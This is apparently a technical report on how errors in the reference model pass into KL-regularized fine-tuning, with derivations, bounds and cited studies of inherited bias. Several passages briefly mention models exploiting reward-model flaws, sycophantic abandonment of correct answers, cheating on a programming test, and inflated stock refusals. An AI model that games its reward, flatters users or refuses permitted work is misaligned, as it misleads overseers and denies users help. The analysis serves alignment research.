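# How errors in the reference model affect KL-constrained fine-tuning

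## The reference model, the KL penalty and the kinds of error

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x, which makes it a policy in the terminology of reinforcement learning. Developers first train the model to predict an enormous body of text, which teaches it to continue almost any document but does little to make it helpful or safe. Alignment fine-tuning comes next, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF rewards the model for responses that people like and penalizes it for moving away from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. The penalty is proportional to a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of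 this form.

The reference model is also a product of training, and its probabilities are never exactly the ones a designer would have chosen, but the KL penalty is still computed from them.

### From demonstrations to the objective

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a convenient example, because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) sets out each stage. OpenAI started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who among other things wrote model answers to prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raised the probability of those answers, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. As a formula, SFT looks for the policy that minimizes

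−E[log π(y|x)],

where the average runs over the demonstrations. Up to a constant, this is KL(demonstrators||π), so SFT pulls the model toward the people who wrote the answers.

Next came the reward model, a second network that gives each response a score r(x,y). Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained the network on every pair within a ranking. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l the loss is

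−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The value of σ is the modelled probability that a person prefers y_w. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the probability. The scores are a rough proxy for quality, because the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons.

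In the last stage OpenAI tuned the SFT model against the reward model, with the original SFT model as the reference π_ref. Leaving aside an optional extra term for pretraining data, the objective is to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π||π_ref), where KL(π||π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

and the expectation runs over responses from the policy π itself.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-reward response, even with a perfect reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application, also used the penalty to keep outputs varied and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model was reliable. In its style tasks, the penalty was part of the goal too, since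 people judged only the style of a text and the penalty was meant to keep it coherent and on topic. When a reference model is used to keep text coherent and on topic, a fault in it is partly a fault in the goal.

In this report, β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of KL divergence from the reference model (a nat is the unit when the logarithms are natural), so a smaller β lets the policy move further from that model. Physicists commonly use β for inverse temperature, which would be 1/β in this notation. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) calls that reciprocal η, so a large η means a weak penalty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses β for the reference model itself.

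### The exact solution

The objective has an exact maximizer. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. A short proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, differentiates with respect to π(y) and sets the result to zero:

r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

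Since β and λ are the same for every response, log π(y) must equal log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

One can also substitute Z π*(y) for π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) in the objective, which turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π||π*).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π* is the only optimum, and the objective at any other policy π is lower by exactly β KL(π||π*).

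In an invented case, three responses have reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and rewards of −2, −1 and 0, shifted so that the best is zero. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. With β = 0.25, it gives them 0.02, 0.34 and 0.64. The reference probability multiplies the weight of each response, and β determines how much reward is needed to override a low reference probability.

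The policy π* is an ideal that training only moves a network's weights toward, since nobody can sum over all possible responses of even a few dozen tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text). Ziegler and colleagues checked the gap in one controlled test, where they knew the reward function and estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million training episodes, their policies were still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. A theorem about π* is therefore weaker evidence about a trained model than it may seem.

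Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood of the evidence that the reward supplies, and π* is the posterior. If r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1, π* is the reference conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Their appendix proves the equivalence for β = 1, with the scale absorbed into the reward, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for general β.

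The same idea works as a sampling procedure. If the highest reward is zero, we can draw a response y from the reference model, keep it with probability exp(r(y)/β), and otherwise discard it and draw again. The kept responses follow π*, and Z is the fraction of draws kept. In the invented case, that fraction is about one in five at β = 1 and one in 64 at β = 0.25.

On this reading, a faulty reference model is a faulty prior, and a small β amounts to strong evidence. No finite reward can raise the probability of a response to which the prior assigns zero. The analogy is limited because the "evidence" is a learned score, not an observation. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account does not yet explain why expected reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence.

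### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the order of its arguments determines which changes it penalizes most. KL(π||π_ref) averages over the responses that the tuned policy produces, so it penalizes taking up behaviour that is rare in the reference more heavily than giving up behaviour that is common there. If the policy gives probability 0.5 to a response that the reference produces once in a million draws, that response alone adds 0.5 × log(500,000), or about 6.6 nats. If the policy instead drops a set of responses that made up half of the reference's output and scales up the rest in proportion, the total divergence is log 2, or about 0.7 nats.

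Swapping the arguments also swaps the penalties. Under KL(π_ref||π), the penalty is infinite if the policy drops any response that the reference can produce, and about 0.7 nats if it moves half of the probability to responses that the reference can't produce.

The first order is attractive for safety because, as Cohen and colleagues argue, it keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference. It forbids outcomes that the reference gives zero probability. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) notes that a policy has a finite value only if it gives those outcomes zero probability too. Other measures of distance are less strict. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is barely affected by a rare response. *Principled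 Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) gives the example of a policy that is within a tiny total variation distance of the optimum but has an infinite KL divergence from the reference, because it gives a small probability to a response that the reference rules out.

This penalty is poorly matched to the way developers make the reference. SFT minimizes the divergence in the other order, KL(demonstrators||π), which increases a lot when the model misses things people write but only slightly when it gives a little probability to things they would never write. The penalty relies on those small probabilities being right.

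### Penalty or budget, total or per token

A designer who fixes β learns only afterwards how far the policy has moved. The designer can instead set an upper limit on KL(π||π_ref), called a KL budget, and maximize reward within it. The optimal policy has the same exponential form, with β taking whatever value makes the policy use the whole budget. In the invented case above, β = 1 corresponds to a budget of 0.15 nats and β = 0.25 to one of 2.7 nats. The two formulations are therefore equivalent for a given problem, but they respond differently when the problem changes. If all the rewards double, the policy moves further from the reference under a fixed β but just as far as before under a fixed budget.

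The choice between a constant penalty and a KL budget matters more in practice than the theory suggests. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β by at most 2 percent per update to steer toward a target of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Cohen and colleagues could not get a constant penalty to work in their experiment. The penalty no longer restrained the agent once it had found a strategy with enough reward, and a penalty strong enough to restrain it kept it from learning anything. They instead built a network that takes the budget as an input and cannot exceed it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), however, reports that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training when the KL divergence reaches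 a threshold.

If a policy produces only responses from a set that has probability p under the reference, its KL divergence from the reference is at least log(1/p) nats. A divergence of ten nats is enough for the policy to always produce an event that the reference produces about once in 22,000 draws.

That figure refers to the total divergence over a whole response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the total KL is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Training code commonly applies the penalty token by token, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and these penalties add up to the total. Dividing the total by the length can make a large divergence look negligible. Ten nats over a conversation of 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token, but it is still enough to allow the one-in-22,000 event. Nearly all of the divergence can also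 come from a handful of tokens. Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to think in totals for this sort of reason.

### Four kinds of error

Write π_ref for the reference the designer intends and π̂_ref for the model whose probabilities actually enter the penalty. The log-error on a response is

δ(y) = log[π̂_ref(y)/π_ref(y)].

The error is positive where the model used gives too much probability, and a factor of two is an error of about 0.7. Applying this definition requires specifying the intended reference. For example, OpenAI's SFT models for InstructGPT began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, judged by their loss on held-out data. OpenAI trained for 16 passes anyway, because longer training improved both the reward scores and the human preference ratings. The extra passes probably added error if the reference is meant to predict the demonstrators, but they removed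 some if it is meant to produce responses that people like.

When the reference model is judged against a group of trusted people, its error is imperfect imitation. Cohen and colleagues study this case, where the designer trusts the people at least to avoid certain bad outcomes. An imitator with finite data cannot rule out everything those people would never do, especially in situations the data do not cover. For example, a model of schoolteachers may assign a small probability to a teacher answering a pupil with silence. The error is also hard to measure, because one can collect samples of what people write but cannot ask them for the probability of a given response.

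Some methods need the reference to describe the source of the preference data, so the reference should be judged against the model that wrote the responses people compared. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method (DPO) that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their procedure draws both responses in a pair from the reference. With a public dataset, the source model may be unavailable, in which case they train a substitute on the preferred responses alone. This reduces the mismatch, but the substitute learns to imitate the preferred responses rather than the source's full range of responses. Identifying a single source can be hard even for a laboratory with full records. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from SFT models, but some came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Xu, Ye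 and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, warn that many RLHF algorithms are highly sensitive to a misspecified reference policy.

A reference can also rank responses that humans judge worse above those they judge better. It ranks a pair correctly when the reference margin, the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, is positive. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that reference models rarely rank pairs accurately on common preference datasets, although developers had probably trained many of them on the preferred responses. Such training doesn't ensure correct rankings, because it shows a model good responses without showing what they are better than. Even a model that imitates its training data perfectly can rank pairs incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues mention common programming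 mistakes, which a model trained on human code will reproduce, while really good code may be rare in the data. Human judgment here provides only an ordering, so δ has no value until someone converts that ordering into a probability distribution.

The last kind of error is using a changed copy of the right model. A team may load the wrong checkpoint (a saved state of the weights), leave an outdated version in place, or quantize the reference, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Wrong settings can also change the reference. Ziegler and colleagues deliberately sharpened theirs by dividing its raw token scores by a temperature below one, 0.7 in several tasks, before turning them into probabilities. Using the unsharpened model in the penalty would have made the reference wrong even though its weights were right. Anyone who still has both the intended reference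 and the changed copy can compute δ directly by running them on the same response.

Changing which copy of the model serves as the reference is not always a mistake, however. Lambert notes that the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites work in which updating the reference improved DPO's results.

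## How an error in the reference passes into the tuned policy

Suppose the training code uses π̂_ref instead of π_ref, with the same reward and β. A short calculation gives the effect on every response for the exact optimum.

### The exact formula

Instead of π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, training now aims at

π̂*(y) = π̂_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Ẑ,

where Ẑ is the new normalizing constant. By the definition of the log-error, π̂_ref(y) = π_ref(y) exp(δ(y)). The formula for π* also lets us replace π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) with Z π*(y). Together these give

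π̂*(y) = π*(y) exp(δ(y)) × Z/Ẑ.

The probabilities must sum to one, so Ẑ/Z has to equal the average of exp(δ) under π*. In logarithms, the result is

log[π̂*(y)/π*(y)] = δ(y) − log E_π*[exp δ].

The first term on the right is the reference's error on the response. The second term is the same for every response and keeps the total probability at one. Errors on other responses change this second term, so a response can gain or lose probability even when the reference is exactly right about it. The formula holds only when δ is finite, which excludes references that wrongly give a response zero probability.

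For example, suppose the reference should give responses A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 but gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The log-errors are 0.29 for A and −0.69 for B. If B earns 1 more unit of reward than A and β = 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds of B by e², or about 7.4. The tuned policy should then give B a probability of 0.83, but it gives B 0.65.

Subtracting the formula for response B from the formula for response A cancels the common term and gives their log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities), with an error of δ(A) − δ(B). In the example this error is 0.98, so the odds of A over B are 2.67 times too high in both the reference used and the tuned policy. The error depends on neither the reward nor β, so changing β does not reduce it, although a strong enough reward can outweigh it. In theory, DPO has the same exact optimum, so it has the same error.

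### A reference error is a reward error

The exponent can absorb the log-error:

π̂_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) = π_ref(y) exp([r(y) + βδ(y)]/β).

Tuning against the wrong reference is therefore the same as tuning against the right one with βδ(y) added to the reward. In the example, the faulty reference has the same effect as a reward model that undervalues B by 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, leaving B with an advantage of only 0.51 over A. Someone who sees only the tuned policy cannot tell whether the reference or the reward model was at fault. A designer who knew δ could cancel the error by subtracting βδ from the reward.

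The relative effect of errors in the reward and the reference depends on β. At β = 0.05, a reward error of 0.1 distorts the policy as much as a log-error of 2 in the reference, which is a factor of 7.4 in the odds. A reward difference of 0.1 can also offset a log-error of that size. Lowering β therefore makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the reward and makes errors in the reference easier to override, provided that the reward distinguishes between the responses.

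### Bounds for small errors

If |δ(y)| is at most ε for every response, exp(δ) lies between exp(−ε) and exp(ε), and so does its average. The common term in the formula is then between −ε and ε, so no log-probability can change by more than 2ε. With ε = 0.1, each probability changes by a factor between 0.82 and 1.22.

The divergence between the two policies has an even smaller bound. Averaging the exact formula under π* and changing the sign gives

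KL(π*||π̂*) = log E_π*[exp δ] − E_π*[δ].

Hoeffding's lemma limits this difference to w²/8 for any random variable that stays within an interval of width w. Here the width is 2ε, so the divergence is at most ε²/2, or 0.005 nats for ε = 0.1. The same limit holds for KL(π̂*||π*), since we can swap the two policies and reverse the sign of δ.

These bounds don't depend on the reward, on β or on how far the policy has moved from its reference, but they require a small error on every response, including responses that almost never appear in samples from the reference. A reference can be accurate about typical behaviour and still fail this condition. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) illustrates the problem in control tasks, where the reference predicts an average action and a spread around it. As the spread shrank, with the average fixed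 at a level that achieved 60 percent of optimal performance, the KL terms and the training gradients exploded, and performance collapsed or improved more slowly. An overly narrow reference gives far too little probability to actions away from the average, so no small ε bounds the error on those actions.

When δ is small but varies, a second-order expansion gives

KL(π*||π̂*) ≈ ½ Var_π*(δ).

Only the variation in δ matters, because adding a constant to δ changes nothing after normalization. The variance is taken under the tuned policy, whereas reference training measures error on demonstrations or other training data. For a small error, the extra loss on data from the intended reference is about half the variance of δ under π_ref, which can be very different from the variance under the tuned policy. Suppose a class of responses has probability 0.001 under the intended reference, and the used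 reference gives it 2.7 times that probability. The extra loss on data from the intended reference is only about 0.0007 nats. If the reward raises the class to half of all responses under π*, the same error produces a loss of 0.12 nats.

### What the error costs in the objective

Any policy π falls short of the best possible objective by β KL(π||π*), as derived earlier, so using the wrong reference costs

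β KL(π̂*||π*),

which is at most βε²/2 when the uniform bound holds. This is the loss in the objective that the designer intended, with the correct reference in the penalty. In the example with A and B, KL(π̂*||π*) is about 0.097 nats, and the loss is 0.048 units of reward. Changing β changes both the probabilities and the loss:

| β | Intended probability of B | Probability with the wrong reference | Loss in the objective |
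|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.048 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.006 |

The odds are wrong by the same factor of 2.67 in every row. At β = 0.25, A appears about 6.8 percent of the time instead of the correct 2.7 percent, even though the loss looks negligible. If A is a harmful reply that the reward model penalizes too lightly, the loss understates the damage because it measures harm only by the reward model's scores.

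More thorough training doesn't correct an error in the reference. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that following the gradient of the regularized objective reduces the KL divergence from the policy to the objective's exact optimum. With a faulty reference in the penalty, that optimum is π̂*, so better optimization brings the policy closer to the wrong target.

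### Errors add up over long responses

The log-error of a response, like its log-probability, is a sum over its tokens. How large this sum gets over a long response depends on whether the token errors have the same sign.

Suppose that a response has 500 tokens and that each token's error is independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. The errors mostly cancel when summed over the response. Their total has a variance of 500 × 0.01², or 0.05, and the tuned policy diverges from the intended one by about half of that, 0.025 nats.

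Now suppose the reference overstates the log-probability of every token by 0.01 nats in one kind of reply, such as a stock refusal, relative to the alternatives. Over 500 tokens the error reaches 5 nats, which multiplies the odds of that kind of reply by about 148. If it should appear 1 percent of the time, it would appear 60 percent of the time. Each token's probability is off by only about 1 percent, so the average error per token can look equally harmless in both cases.

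The uniform bound also weakens as responses get longer. If all we know is that each token's error is at most 0.01, then ε for a 500-token response is 5, and the limit on the divergence is 12.5 nats, which would allow almost any behaviour.

Using several references can reduce their independent errors. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) analyses an objective with a weighted sum of KL penalties, one for each reference. The optimum replaces the single reference with a weighted geometric mean of the references, so their log-errors average with the same weights, up to a constant. Four equally weighted references with independent errors of the same size would cut the variance of the log-error to a quarter. Averaging would not reduce a bias that all four share, and references with overlapping training data may well share such biases.

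### Estimating and clipping the penalty

An implementation can introduce an error even when the reference is right. Training code usually estimates the KL divergence by averaging the log ratio ℓ(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over sampled responses. Many implementations clip ℓ(y) to [−τ, τ] so that a rare extreme value doesn't destabilize training.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the effects of sampling error and clipping error on the objective, treating the reference as fixed. The sampling error shrinks as developers use more prompts and more responses per prompt. For rewards between 0 and 1, its bound is proportional to 1 + 2βτ, so looser clipping requires more samples to reach the same bound. More data does not reduce the clipping error, which is at most β times the average amount that clipping removes from |ℓ(y)| on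 the policy's own responses. For example, if 1 percent of responses have log ratios 20 nats above the threshold, clipping lowers the penalty by 0.2β.

Tang and colleagues recommend choosing τ to balance these two errors. With 10,000 prompts, one response to each and 95 percent confidence, their rule clips about the most extreme 6 percent of log ratios. As the sample grows, the rule clips fewer of them.

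Clipping may be a good way to estimate the objective, but it is risky if the penalty is there for safety. When ℓ(y) exceeds τ, the clipped penalty is the same as if the reference gave the response a probability of π(y)exp(−τ), which is higher than its real probability under the reference. Clipping therefore acts like a positive log-error of ℓ(y) − τ, which is largest on the responses whose probability the policy has raised most. The bounds from Tang and colleagues apply to the value of the objective, so they don't determine how much clipping changes the policy. Tang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which several common estimators of the KL penalty produced biased gradients.

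### When the reference takes sides

The perturbation formula also describes inherited bias. Suppose the designer wants the reference to assign equal probability to two responses, so that only the reward determines which one the tuned policy favors. The error in the log-odds is then the log-odds the reference assigns.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, study this case. Their goal is for the model to give each response a probability that matches the share of people who prefer it. Considering only responses a and b, the tuned policy gives a the probability

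p(a) = p_ref(a) p_reward(a) / [p_ref(a) p_reward(a) + p_ref(b) p_reward(b)],

where p_reward is proportional to exp(r/β). At β = 1, p_reward is the preference share in the reward model, and the tuned policy reproduces it only if the reference is neutral. The distortion occurs even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

They give the example of people who prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30 and a model whose outputs favour apples by 90 to 10. According to the formula, a reference that favours apples by about 79 to 21 is enough to produce this. A smaller β also distorts the preference. At β = 0.5, even a neutral reference turns 70 to 30 into about 84 to 16.

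In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the tuned policy gives zero probability to the response that one group prefers. Complete collapse requires a reference probability of exactly 0 or 1, but less extreme values can produce nearly the same result. If 70 percent of people prefer one of two responses and the reference model gives it a probability of 1 percent, the tuned policy at β = 1 gives it 2.3 percent.

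They suggest that early stopping can reduce the bias but not remove it, since the target is biased. Whether it helps depends on the direction of the reference's bias. In the apples case, the policy starts at 79 percent and moves toward 90, so stopping early keeps it closer to the desired 70. If the reference gives the popular option only 20 percent, training moves the policy up toward 37 percent, so stopping early leaves it further from 70.

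To look for collapse in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared their probabilities. The reference often gave one response a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. This is weaker evidence of lost minority opinions than it looks, because it compares only two particular strings of text, and an opinion can be worded in many ways whose probabilities add up. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the imbalance comes from differences in length, since the probability of a response falls roughly exponentially as it gets longer.

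Their remedy removes the reference's influence among plausible responses. It replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output where the reference probability is above a threshold, and keeps the usual penalty below it. The average divergence between the model's pairwise preferences and those of the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. When they dropped the reference altogether, OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, so a value this high indicates gibberish.) A reference that is neutral between all strings is therefore a poor ideal. The designer needs one set of probabilities that is neutral between sensible answers but strongly favors them over nonsense.

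Other divergences don't solve the problem. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the reference's responses, and KL(π||π_ref) is the case f(u) = u log u. For a smooth f and responses that keep some probability, the optimum has the form

π(y) = π_ref(y) g([r(y) − λ]/β),

where g is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The reference probability is still a multiplying factor. If two responses earn the same reward, g has the same value for both, and they keep exactly the ratio that they had in the reference. When the rewards differ, the error no longer passes through as simply as it does with KL, because a wrong reference also changes λ.

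Equal rewards are common in training on mathematics or code, where an automatic checker gives every correct solution the same score. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering β then does not make a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one. Their method corrects this by raising the reward of good responses that are rare under the reference, using a common good response as the standard. By the exact formula, two equally rewarded responses become equally likely when the rarer one's reward is raised by β times the logarithm of the common-to-rare probability ratio under the reference. In their experiments with language models and chemical models, the method produced more varied outputs without lowering quality. The correction is possible because the desired ratio is known, whereas for most reference errors nobody knows δ well enough to do the same.

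### Measured biases that survive tuning

If the reward doesn't distinguish between two kinds of response, the theory predicts that the reference's lean toward one of them will survive. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide evidence by tracking the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on political and social topics such as immigration and abortion. They used 550 questions, with GPT-4o judging whether the answers were supportive, opposed or neutral. SFT set the stances early, and the choice of data made a large difference. One Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 after SFT on real chatbot conversations, but by only 0.01 after SFT on a synthetic instruction dataset.

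Further training on two standard preference datasets changed the models' stances much less. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the average probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.05 on abortion, 0.11 on immigration, and a more substantial 0.20 on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets mostly took similar stances, so the data provided little signal for changing the models' stances.

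Bhatia and colleagues then built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with two clearly contrasting responses, one supportive and one opposing. PPO still barely changed the model's stance on immigration. The probability of support changed by 0.00 when the data favoured support and by −0.02 when they favoured opposition. DPO raised it by 0.53 when the data favoured support. They attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty, and a smaller β did allow more change. In the exact theory, however, the penalty cannot keep a policy from changing when the reward difference is large compared with β. Either β was too large for the rewards, the reward model had not learned the contrast, or training stopped well short of the optimum.

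The starting weights may also partly explain why stances persist. Bhatia and colleagues tested SimPO, a preference method with no reference model in its loss, and it also left most stances unchanged on the standard datasets. A model that starts from the SFT weights can keep the SFT model's stances because nothing in training pushes it away from them.

*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) found similar persistence in a covert racial bias. The researchers gave a model tweets in African American English and Standard American English and compared the log-probabilities of words that might describe the speaker. In Llama 3 8B, both very favourable and very unfavourable traits were associated with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. This pattern survived DPO and two other preference methods, one of which (ORPO) has no reference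 model. The model's scores for personality traits changed by an average of 0.175 under DPO, but by only 0.053 when SFT came first. Biases that appeared when the prompt named a racial group were easier to change.

*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal 2026 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, provides evidence from a production system. The team compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only SFT after pretraining. The SFT-only and released versions scored similarly on tests of misalignment, unsafe responses, excessive refusal and cheating on a programming task. The team had not expected this and does not claim that it holds for other model families. The comparison covers all the training after SFT, so it can't separate the effect of a KL penalty from the effect of rewards that would have caused little change even without one.

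Some biases enter during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage that usually supplies the reference. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined cases where a model could give the right answer but abandoned it because of a cue in the prompt. The rate of these cases rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent in the SFT model. A KL penalty toward the SFT model would also preserve this behavior, unless the reward counts against it. Other biases may originate in pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separates the sources of 32 cognitive biases by fine-tuning models on each other's instruction data and repeating the training with different random seeds. Its title attributes the origin of the biases to pretraining and a lesser influence to fine-tuning.

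The reward model may share the reference model's bias, and would then fail to correct it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) studied ten leading reward models, each built on either Llama or Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across 54 prompts, the Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement, while the Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships.

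Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the log-probabilities of the underlying language models. They treated the log ratio between two models as an implicit reward, which is the same equivalence that turns δ into βδ. After weighting this ratio to suppress tokens that neither model would produce, they found that "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons of a Llama model with a Gemma model. Errors in the reward and the reference can therefore point in the same direction when both come from the same base model, though this result doesn't establish which family is closer to what a designer would want.

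If the reward model overstates the reward of each response by e(y), the total error in the log-odds of a against b is

δ(a) − δ(b) + [e(a) − e(b)]/β.

Suppose the reference overstates the odds of a over b by a factor of 1.5, and the reward model overrates a by 0.1 relative to b. At β = 0.1, the reward error alone multiplies the odds by 2.7, and the two errors together multiply them by 4.1.

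## Why errors about rare responses can be amplified

A factor-of-two error in the reference shifts the log-odds by the same amount whether the response is common or rare, but its effect on the response's probability varies. If a response has a reference probability of one in a million, doubling that probability has almost no effect on the reference model's output. After tuning, the same doubling can change the response's probability by several percentage points, because the factor exp(r(y)/β) multiplies both the small probability and the error in it.

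### A one-in-a-million response

Suppose the intended reference gives one response a probability of 10⁻⁶, and that response's reward is 10β higher than the reward shared by all the others. Tuning multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so its tuned probability is 2.2 percent. If the used reference gives it 2 × 10⁻⁶ instead, the tuned probability is 4.2 percent. The total variation distance is only 10⁻⁶ between the two references but about 0.0206 between the tuned policies, so tuning amplifies the error about 20,600 times.

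The usual checks on a reference would not detect this error. In a million samples from each model, the response would appear about once from the intended reference and twice from the one used. The extra loss on data from the intended reference is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ nats per response. Even if the used reference gave the response a probability of 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times too high, the extra loss would still be under 10⁻⁴ nats, but the tuned model would give the response a probability of 69 percent.

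The same arithmetic applies to the total probability of a class of responses that earn the same reward, such as all the responses that exploit the same flaw in the reward model. This total matters more in practice, because almost any particular response of a few hundred tokens has a probability far below one in a million.

### A bound on the amplification

On the Bayesian reading of the exact solution, in which the reference is the prior and the tuned policy is the posterior, this is an old question in statistics: how much does a posterior change when the prior does? Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proved a general bound. To apply it to fine-tuning, define

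Φ(y) = (r_max − r(y))/β,

where r_max is the highest reward. Φ is the shortfall of a response from the best one, in units of β. It is never negative, which the theorem requires. The tuned policy is then π_ref(y) exp(−Φ(y))/Z, where Z is the average of exp(−Φ) under the reference, or equivalently the fraction of draws kept in the sampling procedure described earlier. Writing TV for total variation distance, Sprungk's bound is

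TV(π*, π̂*) ≤ (2/Z) × TV(π_ref, π̂_ref).

In the example, Z is 4.64 × 10⁻⁵, so the bound allows an amplification of about 43,100, roughly twice what actually happens.

Tuning raises the probability of any response by a factor of at most 1/Z. The ratio of a response's tuned probability to its reference probability is exp(−Φ(y))/Z. This ratio is largest for the best response, where Φ is zero and the ratio equals 1/Z. In the three-response case from the first section, tuning at β = 0.25 raised the best response's probability from 0.01 to 0.64, so 1/Z was 64.

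Wang and Gorodetsky (2025), in *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches*, halve the constant from 2/Z to 1/Z. No smaller constant would work for every error. If the used reference in the example drops the rare response, the references differ by 10⁻⁶ and the tuned policies by 2.16 percent, an amplification of exactly 1/Z, or about 21,550. Their bound also holds with the normalizing constant of either reference, which is useful because a designer usually has only the used one.

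Sprungk also gives a version for KL divergence. It requires that neither reference rules out a response that the other allows:

KL(π*||π̂*) ≤ [KL(π_ref||π̂_ref) + KL(π̂_ref||π_ref)] / min(Z, Ẑ).

For the doubled probability, this gives an upper bound of 0.015 nats. The true divergence is 0.0064 nats, which is small but about 20,000 times the divergence between the two references.

Estimating Z from samples is risky. Someone who draws 100,000 responses from the intended reference has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the rare one. All the sampled rewards would then be equal, and the estimate of Z would be 1, which would suggest no amplification. A safer approach is to bound Z using a known range of rewards. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, Z is at least exp(−R/β), so the amplification is at most exp(R/β). For rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1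 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

A small KL divergence from the reference is no reassurance either. For the exact optimum,

KL(π*||π_ref) = log(1/Z) − E_π*[Φ].

In the example, log(1/Z) is about 10, but the divergence is only 0.19 nats because most responses from the tuned policy still have rewards 10β below the best. A developer monitoring the divergence would think the policy had hardly changed, even though the policy is extremely sensitive to an error about one response.

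### Which errors grow and which fade

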